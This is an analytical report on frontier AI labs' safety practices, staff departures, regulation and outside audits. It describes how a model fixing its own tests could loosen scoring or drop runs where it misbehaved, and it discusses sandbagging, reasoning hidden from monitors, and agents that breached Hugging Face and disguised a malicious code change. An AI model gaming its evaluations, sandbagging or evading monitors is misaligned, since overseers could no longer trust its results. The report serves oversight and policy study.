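Anthropic disclosed in the Opus 4.6 system card that staff had used the model extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could interfere with the tests meant to measure it, and that teams on compressed timelines might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

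Such interference could be subtle. A model asked to repair a broken test could loosen the scoring rule slightly, or classify a run in which it misbehaved as a software error and drop it. An engineer with a week to review the repair would probably notice, but one with an hour might be relieved that the test worked and look no further.

Anthropic judged that the risk was not significant for Opus 4.6 because it thinks its usual training is unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent goals, and it found no evidence of any. The second reason is slightly circular, since some of that evidence comes from tests the model may have helped to fix. The first reason does not depend on those tests, but it is a belief about training, not a measurement. Anthropic deserves credit for raising the problem itself. It could reduce the problem easily enough by having an older model or a person check every change the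 new model makes to its own tests.

The card also shows how much staff now leave to AI. To look for sandbagging, Anthropic had an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, grade 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. Researchers then read the grader's comments on the transcripts it had flagged and found no explicit sandbagging. They separately found eight tasks on which later snapshots did worse than earlier ones, and could explain six of these declines. For the other two, both on weapons-related subjects, "a cursory investigation" suggested harmless variation, and Anthropic said it would keep watching for such declines. That may well be the right conclusion, but sandbagging would also appear as an unexplained drop in a dangerous ability, and with more time the researchers could have investigated further.

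### Whether release counts as a test

OpenAI's main answer to the limits of testing is "iterative deployment", which means releasing a model, watching what goes wrong and strengthening the safeguards. Users find rare problems that testers are likely to miss. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one in every million conversations. A team that runs 10,000 tests has about a 1% chance of seeing it, while a product that handles 100 million conversations a day will produce about 100 examples daily.

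Robinson argued in his October 2026 resignation essay that this approach makes periodic failures inevitable, and that the failures grow as models become more capable (Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*). Miles Brundage, the former head of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, agreed and said he regretted helping to spread the idea. In an exchange that thezvi reproduces, Brundage accepted learning from experience what a company can't learn any other way, but objected to shipping models with known flaws when doing so "doesn't actually speed up learning but just speeds up shipping".

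An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon replied that iterative deployment had been "a massive success". Roon argued that if AI has now become too dangerous to scale much further, the industry will have learned that from iterative deployment. Brundage partly conceded the point, saying that people use the term for very different things and that he regretted the licence it gave people to be sloppy.

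Brundage's distinction is more useful than a verdict for or against the whole idea, but the flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows how hard it can be to apply. Users exposed a problem that OpenAI's launch tests had missed, which supports roon's view. But expert testers had already sensed that something was off, and a few more weeks of testing might have allowed OpenAI to measure the problem without involving the public.

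The defence works best for harms that are common, visible and reversible. It works badly for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because the first clear evidence might be an outbreak. It also fails for a model that people can download and keep. Even for ordinary products, the users who discover a flaw are often the people it harms, and few of them know they are part of a test.

Before launching GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI knew that its monitors could miss sandbagging by the model, at least when testers told it to try. By monitoring customers' use of Astra, OpenAI will learn about misbehaviour the monitors detect, but not how often Astra evades them, so in this respect the release fits Brundage's objection.

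A company can get many of the benefits of iterative deployment from a smaller release. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners, it planned to apply what it learned to later model releases. The partners knew what they were getting, and the UK institute tested the newer and more capable checkpoint while access was still restricted. Rare problems take longer to appear with fewer users, and partners who chose to take part may not use a model the way the public would. But a limited release lets a company keep testing while it earns money from the model, which should make its executives more willing to accept a longer testing period.

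## Who left, who was fired and what reasons they gave

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned in October 2026. In an Atlantic essay titled "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", he gave the company's habit of fixing problems after release as one of his reasons. His role had required him to state, before each major launch, what the tests had and hadn't established.

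Robinson attributed OpenAI's sprints "from one launch to the next" to the kind of people who run AI companies. In passages quoted in Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’*, he wrote that these leaders had succeeded through "extreme confidence" and so began with "unimpeded optimism" about solving problems as they arise. He recommended drawing on safety expertise from other fields and developing new alignment science before anyone builds much more capable models.

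OpenAI replied that it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its monitoring to catch bad behaviour earlier in training. These measures should help, but they don't give staff more time between launches. Robinson admitted that essays like his had become "something of a cliché".

### Why people resigned

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who joined OpenAI in 2022, quit in April 2024. He wrote that he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as AI reached human-level ability, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*. That August, he estimated that nearly half of OpenAI's roughly 30 staff working on the safety of human-level AI had left. He told Goldman that nobody had coordinated the exits and that people were "sort of individually giving up".

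Kokotajlo also complained of a "chilling effect" on research about the risks of human-level AI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what researchers could publish. OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record and agreed that "rigorous debate" about the risks was crucial. Kokotajlo acknowledged that some of those who stayed had moved to teams where they could do similar work, so the company had not lost half the research.

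Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, said a main reason he resigned in October 2024 was to publish more freely. OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed what it published, that he found it hard to write about all the subjects he thought important. He also wanted to be more independent of the industry he studied. Brundage now runs a nonprofit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, so he has a professional interest in the view that they can't check themselves.

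Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher on the same team, left the following month. She wrote that she had been unsettled by some of the past year's changes and by the loss of so many people who had shaped OpenAI's culture. With Brundage gone and the team broken up, she thought she could do more good outside the company.

John Schulman left OpenAI for Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on research. He wrote that he was not leaving for lack of support, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in alignment. Departing executives are often polite about their employers, but his statement is still direct evidence that not everyone who left had given up on the company.

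Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026. In his letter, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen, in himself and at the company, how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he gave no example of a decision that went wrong. The letter gives outsiders very little to check, so it is weak evidence about how Anthropic treats its safety teams. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) treated that week's resignations at OpenAI and Anthropic as part of one story.

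The most widely read resignation of 2026 was that of Jacob Coxon, who announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, not on a safety team. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and wrote that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

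Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it, though he did not claim it was fake (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He believed that researchers could see the danger but carried on because they expected a competitor to go faster if they stopped. He was well placed to judge how fast the models were improving, but less so to know whether a safety team had enough chips. Anthropic had recently said that it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Several of his former colleagues backed him while keeping their jobs (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*).

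The table sorts these resignations by the main reason each person gave.

| Main reason | Who left, and when | On a safety team? | The person's own account | What others added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Jan Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Yes | Team was "struggling for compute"; long dispute over priorities | Kahn's sources said executives often refused the team's requests |
| Authority | Nobody | – | Kokotajlo said later that safety-minded staff were losing influence | – |
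| Time | David Robinson, OpenAI, October 2026 | Yes | Too little care between launches; overconfident culture | Mint placed it among other upheavals in OpenAI's safety division |
| Culture | Daniel Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Yes (governance) | Lost confidence that OpenAI would act responsibly | Transformer linked the wave of exits to the 2023 board crisis |
| Culture | Rosie Campbell, OpenAI, November 2024 | Yes (policy) | Unsettled by changes and the loss of colleagues | – |
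| Culture | Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Yes | Hard to let values govern actions | Barrett presented the week's exits as warnings about AI |
| Freedom to publish | Miles Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Yes (policy) | Wanted independence and fewer limits on publishing | – |
| Other | John Schulman, OpenAI, August 2024 | Yes | Wanted hands-on alignment work; did not lack support | Goldman listed him in the "exodus" |
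| Other | Jacob Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | No | Both companies are racing recklessly | Curi described it as an attack on Anthropic's safety practices |
| None quoted | Seven other researchers, OpenAI, 2024 | Yes, by Kokotajlo's count | – | Kokotajlo suspected they shared his doubts |
| None quoted | Chris Clark and Sherry Lachman, OpenAI, by May 2024 | No | – | Transformer mentioned them in its story on lost safety talent |

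Only Leike named a shortage of compute among his main complaints. Most of the others had stopped trusting the company's judgement, or wanted to work somewhere else. Nobody in the table said they resigned because an executive overruled them on a particular launch. Such disputes may be rare, or people who have signed confidentiality agreements may not describe them.

### What staff risked by explaining themselves

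Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, or promises not to say anything negative about the company, that were linked to their shares. Anyone who spoke out could miss lucrative chances to sell, according to The Financial Gazette's *OpenAI employees want protections to speak out on ‘serious risks’ of AI*. Kokotajlo said he gave up his equity so he could criticise the company. After the terms became public, OpenAI said it would release former staff from them and that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares.

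Anthropic had put non-disparagement terms in some severance agreements too. In July 2024 one of its co-founders said the company was removing them and would not enforce the old ones.

These agreements distort the record, so silence from someone who left OpenAI before May 2024 doesn't show that they were happy there. Those who did speak had to be unusually alarmed or able to afford the loss, so they were probably more critical than the average person who left.

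The agreements can also make it look as though conditions suddenly got worse. Suppose ten unhappy people leave in each of two years, and the agreements keep nine of the first ten quiet. If the company then releases everyone from the agreements, those nine can speak along with the ten who leave in the second year. The public hears one complaint in the first year and up to 19 in the second, though nothing inside the company has changed. Some of the criticism made public in mid-2024 was about events months or years earlier.

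Ordinary confidentiality agreements stayed in force. In June 2024, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two from Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". About half signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). The signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public with confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

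Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* objected that the group called OpenAI reckless but offered few details. That is a reasonable complaint, but the signers were also saying that they were not free to give details. A reader can't tell from such a letter whether there was something serious to reveal. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed it, gave the company credit for dropping the non-disparagement terms but said that staff might still fear being "fired and sued for damages". (California has since protected some disclosures about catastrophic risk.)

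### The dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers: Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation. Wang had coined the term "pacing" for slowing the most advanced AI development so that safety work can catch up, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

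All three had worked to keep models' reasoning readable. Models now write out their reasoning before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought, and investigators got much of what they learned about the Hugging Face agents from reading it. GPT-6 Astra needs to write down less of its reasoning. A model processes text through a stack of layers, and Astra sends information back through some of them before it produces the next word. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem* explains that a model with 100 layers used twice might reason nearly as well as one with 200, at lower cost, but more of that reasoning happens where nobody can read it. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that Astra's computation per word was no more than about twice as deep as GPT-4's. Critics worried more about how the technique would be used in later models.

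Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, which carries a Wall Street Journal investigation, gives the fullest account of what happened next. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal that companies avoid less readable designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an internal channel that included Pachocki, and by August he and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal. Balesni said he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive, got OpenAI's permission to talk to Greenblatt about it, and removed company secrets before sharing it. METR also hired Greenblatt as a contractor to help read the Hugging Face logs. Korbak messaged him on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

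On 1 September, The Information published a story about Astra's new technique. OpenAI opened a leak investigation within weeks. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to him to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI summoned all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

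Each reported being given a different reason. Korbak wrote that the only reason OpenAI gave him was how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added, in a post reproduced by The Indian Express (2026). Balesni was told that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking. Wang was told that she had accessed an executive's email. She wrote that OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, that IT had not acted on her request to remove it, and that she told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

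On 8 October the fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members, its Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they denied being the source of The Information's story and wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time". They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside assessors inside the company, to preserve its ability to monitor its models, and to keep its researchers talking openly with outside researchers. In a passage quoted in the blogger Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, they also asked the company to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

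The researchers believed that OpenAI had punished them for safety advocacy. Korbak thought he was fired because he had warned about monitoring for months. The Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He later sounded less sure, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him hoped the cause was a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep".

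OpenAI denied that the firings had anything to do with raising safety concerns. In a statement on 9 October, its research leaders wrote that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described. The leaders agreed with the letter about monitoring and outside assessors, and praised the three researchers' work. OpenAI told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once. It told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the firings.

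Companies like OpenAI have real secrets to protect. For example, when Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's, it told its own staff not to share model architectures with them. If OpenAI suspected a leak about architecture and found that staff had exchanged disappearing messages with the suspected recipient, it could hardly ignore that, since nobody could check what the messages said. But disappearing messages are common among security-minded people in Silicon Valley, and Greenblatt denied giving confidential information to The Information.

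Wang's case is the hardest to reconcile with OpenAI's public account. She was told the problem was her access to an executive's email, but a company spokeswoman told the Journal that OpenAI had no problem with the access itself. The company may have objected to something Wang did with that access, but she says she shared nothing and reported the mistake at once.

Both sides could be partly right. The researchers' safety work required constant contact with outsiders, so a sudden tightening of the rules on outside contact would affect them most, even if no executive wanted to silence them. Their colleagues would still have reason to worry, because an employee who wants to raise a concern needs to know what is allowed, and OpenAI's statement of 9 October did not address the request to spell that out.

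OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what information the three mishandled, who received it, whether it reached The Information or anyone else who shouldn't have had it, or what the further breach of trust was. It said it generally keeps employment matters private. That is normally a good policy, but it also protects the employees, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them with specific concerns. The company could ask an independent lawyer to read the investigation file and report whether the evidence supports the dismissals, without publishing secrets.

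The researchers' fear that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to drop METR has proved only partly right. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, but Zvi points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that METR's first assignment is narrower than what METR had proposed. The three researchers think OpenAI has retreated from Sam Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators employee-like access. Balesni wrote that in his last week he asked colleagues why assessors were still negotiating over small improvements in access, and that nobody had a good answer.

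Wang wrote that the three were not the first people OpenAI had pushed out in suspicious circumstances. In April 2024 the company fired two members of its Superalignment team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. He believed OpenAI really fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Zvi's *OpenAI #8* cautioned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side, though OpenAI had not responded more than a week later. Aschenbrenner did say that OpenAI told him exactly which act it had fired him for.

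### What departures can prove

A large company will probably produce a public critic whether or not it treats its safety staff well. Suppose 2% of safety staff at a well-run company resign and complain publicly each year, compared with 6% at a badly run one. If each company has 100 safety staff, the chance of at least one such resignation in a year is 87% at the first and 99.8% at the second. News that somebody has quit in protest is therefore almost no evidence about which kind of company it is. The number of people who quit and the details they give are much better evidence.

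The number at OpenAI in 2024 does look high. If 14 of 30 people left in about eight months, the group was losing staff at a rate of 61% a year. At 15% a year, about three of the 30 would have left in that time, and at 30%, about six. A smaller count by Transformer also suggests high turnover. Of ten people who contributed to the announcement of OpenAI's alignment grants in December 2023, excluding administrative and communications staff, only three were still at the company in May 2024. One of those three, Collin Burns, had left by August.

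These figures still need to be compared with turnover among OpenAI's other researchers in the same months, because competitors were trying to hire all of them. No frontier AI company appears to publish turnover by team. Kokotajlo also decided who counted as working on the safety of human-level AI. And people don't leave independently of one another. Campbell left partly because Brundage had, so one bad decision, or one good offer from a competitor, can lead several people to leave.

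Even if the turnover was abnormal, poor conditions for safety work may not fully explain it. In November 2023 about 95% of OpenAI's staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring back Altman. Transformer named eight safety-minded people who left in the following months, and four of them (Aschenbrenner, Cullen O'Keefe, Kokotajlo and Leike) appear not to have signed. If signing were unrelated to leaving, one would expect fewer than one non-signer among the eight. Some of the 2024 exits were probably due to distrust of Altman or discomfort at having been on the losing side. Such distrust is partly a safety issue, because staff who don't trust the chief executive have little reason to trust promises about compute.

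People who leave also get more attention than people who stay. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how public interest in AI risk surged after Coxon's post. A researcher who is content, or who is worried but thinks the work is worth doing, rarely makes the news. Counting public letters also exaggerates the number of critics, because the same former employees can sign several. Fortune reported that Steven Adler, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, Gretchen Krueger and Girish Sastry signed both a court brief and an open letter opposing OpenAI's restructuring in April 2025.

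People who stay may also be dissatisfied. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied to Coxon's posts that "Jacob is correct here". Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The two men largely agreed about the danger but disagreed about whether to keep working at Anthropic, so a count of resignations would include only one of them.

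The petition for a slower pace of AI development suggests that worry about speed is common among people who have kept their jobs. Wang put the number of signers at 1,386 and guessed that they made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier AI companies. The petition asks the government to slow the whole industry, however, and signing it is not the same as complaining about one's own employer.

Where people go after leaving affects how much weight to give their criticism. Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic, which benefits when OpenAI looks careless. Coxon said he was leaving the industry and, according to Zvi's *AI #195*, pledged in November to donate his equity. This makes it harder to argue that money shaped what he wrote, but it doesn't make his forecasts more accurate.

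Departures are most informative when the person describes something specific that they could see firsthand and that other evidence can confirm. Leike's complaint about compute meets both conditions fairly well, because several other people later gave figures. So does Robinson's complaint about speed, because outside evaluators have reported short testing windows.

### What a team loses when senior people go

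Influence over how a company uses its chips, such as Ilya Sutskever had at OpenAI, belongs to the person rather than the job. It comes from past results, years of working with the other executives, and the company's fear that the person will leave. A successor gets the title and a place in the meetings but has to earn that influence. At a company that sets compute budgets every quarter, a team that goes four months without a leader will have no one in that role for at least one round of budgeting.

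Researchers get much of their influence over AI companies from the companies' fear of losing them. Curi reports that top researchers are so scarce that pay packages have reached hundreds of millions of dollars, and that some have used their position to oppose company policy. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees also said they had helped push the company towards working with state lawmakers on regulation. OpenAI said that what it sees in its own technology ultimately drives its policies. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin likewise argues that companies worry that staff will decide they work for "the bad guys".

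A researcher can carry out a threat to resign only once. Coxon's exit had a large effect on public debate, and it didn't shrink any safety team because he worked on pretraining. When a senior safety researcher leaves, the public may learn something, but the team loses someone who can make executives nervous.

Teams also lose unwritten knowledge. Korbak knew what METR had asked for, what OpenAI had agreed to provide, and which records would answer which questions. His replacement will have to learn this as new assessors arrive. These assessors depend on employees to point them to the right records. Wang said she worried that staff would now be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", and Korbak reported hearing the same fear from former colleagues. Both have an obvious interest in this claim, but it is plausible because OpenAI has not explained what employees may tell assessors.

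When a safety researcher leaves, the field loses less than the company does. Leike went on studying alignment at Anthropic, and Brundage now publishes freely. But a researcher who has joined a competitor can't read the test results for OpenAI's next model, or object to them shortly before the launch.

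## What laws and outside assessors require

When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team in May 2024, no law in force required it to give a safety team any compute. The European Union, California and New York have since adopted rules for companies that build the most capable models, and in autumn 2026 several of those companies also promised to let outsiders check their safety work. Neither the rules nor the promises specify a share of compute for safety.

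### The rules and who has to follow them

The most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which independent experts wrote to help companies comply with the bloc's AI Act. The chapter sets out ten commitments, from writing a safety framework to reporting incidents. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must still demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

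The European Commission lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon as signatories of *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not listed. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The framework must describe the company's internal governance, but the company decides what that governance is. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.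 Neither law sets a minimum for safety compute or testing time.

A federal law may override the state laws. Wiblin criticised Anthropic for quietly circulating a draft federal bill that would stop states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, get independent evaluations or report incidents. Under the draft, the federal government could halt a training run only by proving to a court that there was an imminent risk, and each order would expire after 45 days. The bill would remove much of what the states now require, though a single national standard would be simpler for companies to follow.

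### Compute for safety staff

The EU code requires a company's management to oversee the allocation of "appropriate" resources to the people responsible for managing risk. These resources include staff, money, information and computing power. The code defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, which lets the company decide how much to provide.

The duty also covers only people responsible for the risks of the company's own models, so a team studying how to control a future superintelligence might not be covered. OpenAI could plausibly have given the Superalignment team its reported 1% to 2% of compute and still complied.

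A less prominent clause, which may be more useful, requires the company to report to the EU's AI Office, for each model, the access and other resources it gave its internal evaluators and any outside ones. Officials who compare these reports across launches could notice that a team's resources were shrinking. The public may never see the details, because companies have to publish only summaries of the reports, and only where that helps to assess or reduce risk.

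A dollar pledge is easier to check than a commitment to "appropriate" resources, but a company can set it very low. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years, an average of at least $50 million a quarter. Even if research took only a tenth of Anthropic's third-quarter compute bill of nearly $10 billion, and safety got 6% of the research share, the company would already be spending nearly $60 million a quarter on safety.

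### Authority over launches

The code allows a company to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. The company writes its own criteria, but they must include a safety margin for problems such as weak tests or safeguards that fail. It must then explain to the AI Office how it decided and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. These rules wouldn't have stopped Google from launching Bard over its reviewers' objections, but Google would have had to give a regulator its reasons.

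The code also offers a model reporting structure, and a company that adopts it can presume that it has divided responsibility for risk properly. The executives who run research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates, a board committee oversees them, and another executive, with no responsibility for research or products, monitors the whole process. This is a sensible answer to the dispute over OpenAI's merger of safety and research, because it integrates the two but still has one senior person monitoring risk who isn't responsible for launching products.

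It isn't clear that either OpenAI or Anthropic has such a person, since the executives responsible for safety at both have also had research duties. That doesn't put either company in breach, because another executive may do the monitoring, and a company can meet the commitment in a different way if it can justify doing so.

OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general go further than the code on authority because they give a board committee the power to halt a release.

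### Time for evaluators

The code's most concrete number is its minimum of 20 working days for most evaluations. METR had less than that with GPT-5 (three weeks, or about 15 working days), and Apollo Research had three days with GPT-6 Astra. But the 20 days are guidance on what is adequate, so a company can argue that a particular test needed less time.

Signatories must also bring in outside evaluators before release. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) lists two exceptions: when the company has already shown that the model is about as safe as an earlier one, and when it can't find qualified evaluators after reasonable efforts. The company can choose whom to invite. Anthropic left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing Claude Mythos 5.1, but this doesn't seem to break the rule because American groups tested the model.

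A company must normally send the AI Office its report by the day it releases the model. The office can accept the full report up to 15 working days late if the company is acting in good faith and promptly sends an interim report justifying its decision to release the model.

The code is stricter after a release. Companies must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale, its reasoning where available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. They can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally can't delay publication of a finding by more than 30 working days. These rules are valuable, but they don't give testers more time before a launch.

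### Protection for staff who raise concerns

SB 53 protects employees who work on catastrophic risks when they report a serious danger to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous way to report internally. The EU code lists signs of a healthy risk culture, such as not punishing staff for giving regulators information the staff reasonably believe is true. The EU also has a separate directive on whistleblowers.

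These protections are a poor fit for the three researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026. Their dispute with the company was largely about how they had communicated with outside safety researchers, and a Signal message to a nonprofit does not count as a report to a regulator. Much of the useful contact between safety staff and outsiders is similarly informal.

The code suggests surveying staff anonymously about whether they feel comfortable raising concerns, an inexpensive check that companies could adopt immediately. If OpenAI had published such a survey before and after it merged safety with research, outsiders would have less need to guess the merger's effect from resignations.

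### The promises of autumn 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. The company monitors its models, an internal team tests whether the monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator tests the monitoring again, and an independent board committee receives both sets of results and makes sure the problems get fixed.

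That is a reasonable design, but the accord names no common auditor or testing method and creates no new law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to companies as "police yourselves".

OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists their tasks. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment evaluations, and Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. OpenAI has begun to carry out its plan, but the assessors have yet to report.

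Apollo is sending six people for four months, and OpenAI is supplying the compute for its tests. According to terms quoted by Zvi, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its two reports, but not just because a finding is unflattering. The terms are weaker on what Apollo learns from talking to staff, which it can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal.

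Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI chooses which staff Apollo may interview and must approve the models, documents and researchers that Transluce sees. The objection is fair, because an assessor checking whether safety staff get enough chips would depend on OpenAI to choose someone willing to complain.

Anthropic has promised its embedded evaluators access comparable to an employee's, which is broader than OpenAI's terms. The first evaluator it named is the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company. Accenture may do the job well, but it has more to lose from a harsh report than METR, which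 doesn't take payment for such assessments. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

A University of Cambridge paper published in late September called on governments to urgently find out how companies are automating AI research. Its authors include Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, senior figures at OpenAI and Anthropic respectively, who wrote in a personal capacity, according to TVN24's *Eksperci AI ostrzegają przed "eksplozją inteligencji". Apel do rządów*. A government could give itself a legal right to that information, whereas Apollo has to negotiate for it.

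### Six days inside OpenAI

METR's review of the Hugging Face breach is the clearest example of what invited outsiders can learn. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt, then of Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits between 29 July and 16 August 2026. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), answers seven questions agreed with OpenAI, all about what the agents did and why.

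The investigators' first visit was supposed to be the only one. OpenAI gave them about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and eventually supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader search, some of which overlapped with the first set. With the extra time, the investigators corrected at least one basic mistake. They had thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in the agents' project, but on the third visit they learned that it was the name of an agent directing many of the others.

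They also checked whether the transcripts were complete. OpenAI had given them a copy of the message board that the agents used to coordinate, so they picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that the agents in the transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board. Because OpenAI supplied both datasets, the check couldn't rule out deliberate tampering, but it would have exposed a careless or selective sample.

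No human could have read the 1,300 transcripts in six days. Many ran to millions of tokens, and even at an average of one million, they would total about a billion words, which would take more than 30 years to read full-time. The investigators therefore gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, which also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. The model made errors that the investigators missed for some time, and they could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. When an agent disguised a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, one AI reviewer suggested that this was less worrying because the other agents had approved it.

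OpenAI supplied all the compute for this work. The investigators used about $400,000 of free credits, and OpenAI raised their rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute over the three visits. They could not search the company's systems themselves or run the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had also blocked its own researchers from using that model.

The investigation did not cover the issues that matter most for safety teams. The investigators did not assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards were adequate or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. None of the seven questions covered whether staff had foreseen the problem and been ignored. The Decoder reported that METR thinks a full investigation of causes could take weeks or months.

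OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings but admitted that some of their editorial judgements reflected a wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future. This is a good argument for making such access compulsory, because investigators with a legal right to enter wouldn't have to worry about being invited back.

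Ordinary evaluations have similar limits. METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's public write-up.

### Objections to outside rules

Companies will certainly comply only on paper to some extent. They can appoint a committee, call any budget appropriate and produce a long report that nobody reads. But written reasons are still useful after something goes wrong, because a regulator can compare what a company claimed before a launch with what its staff knew.

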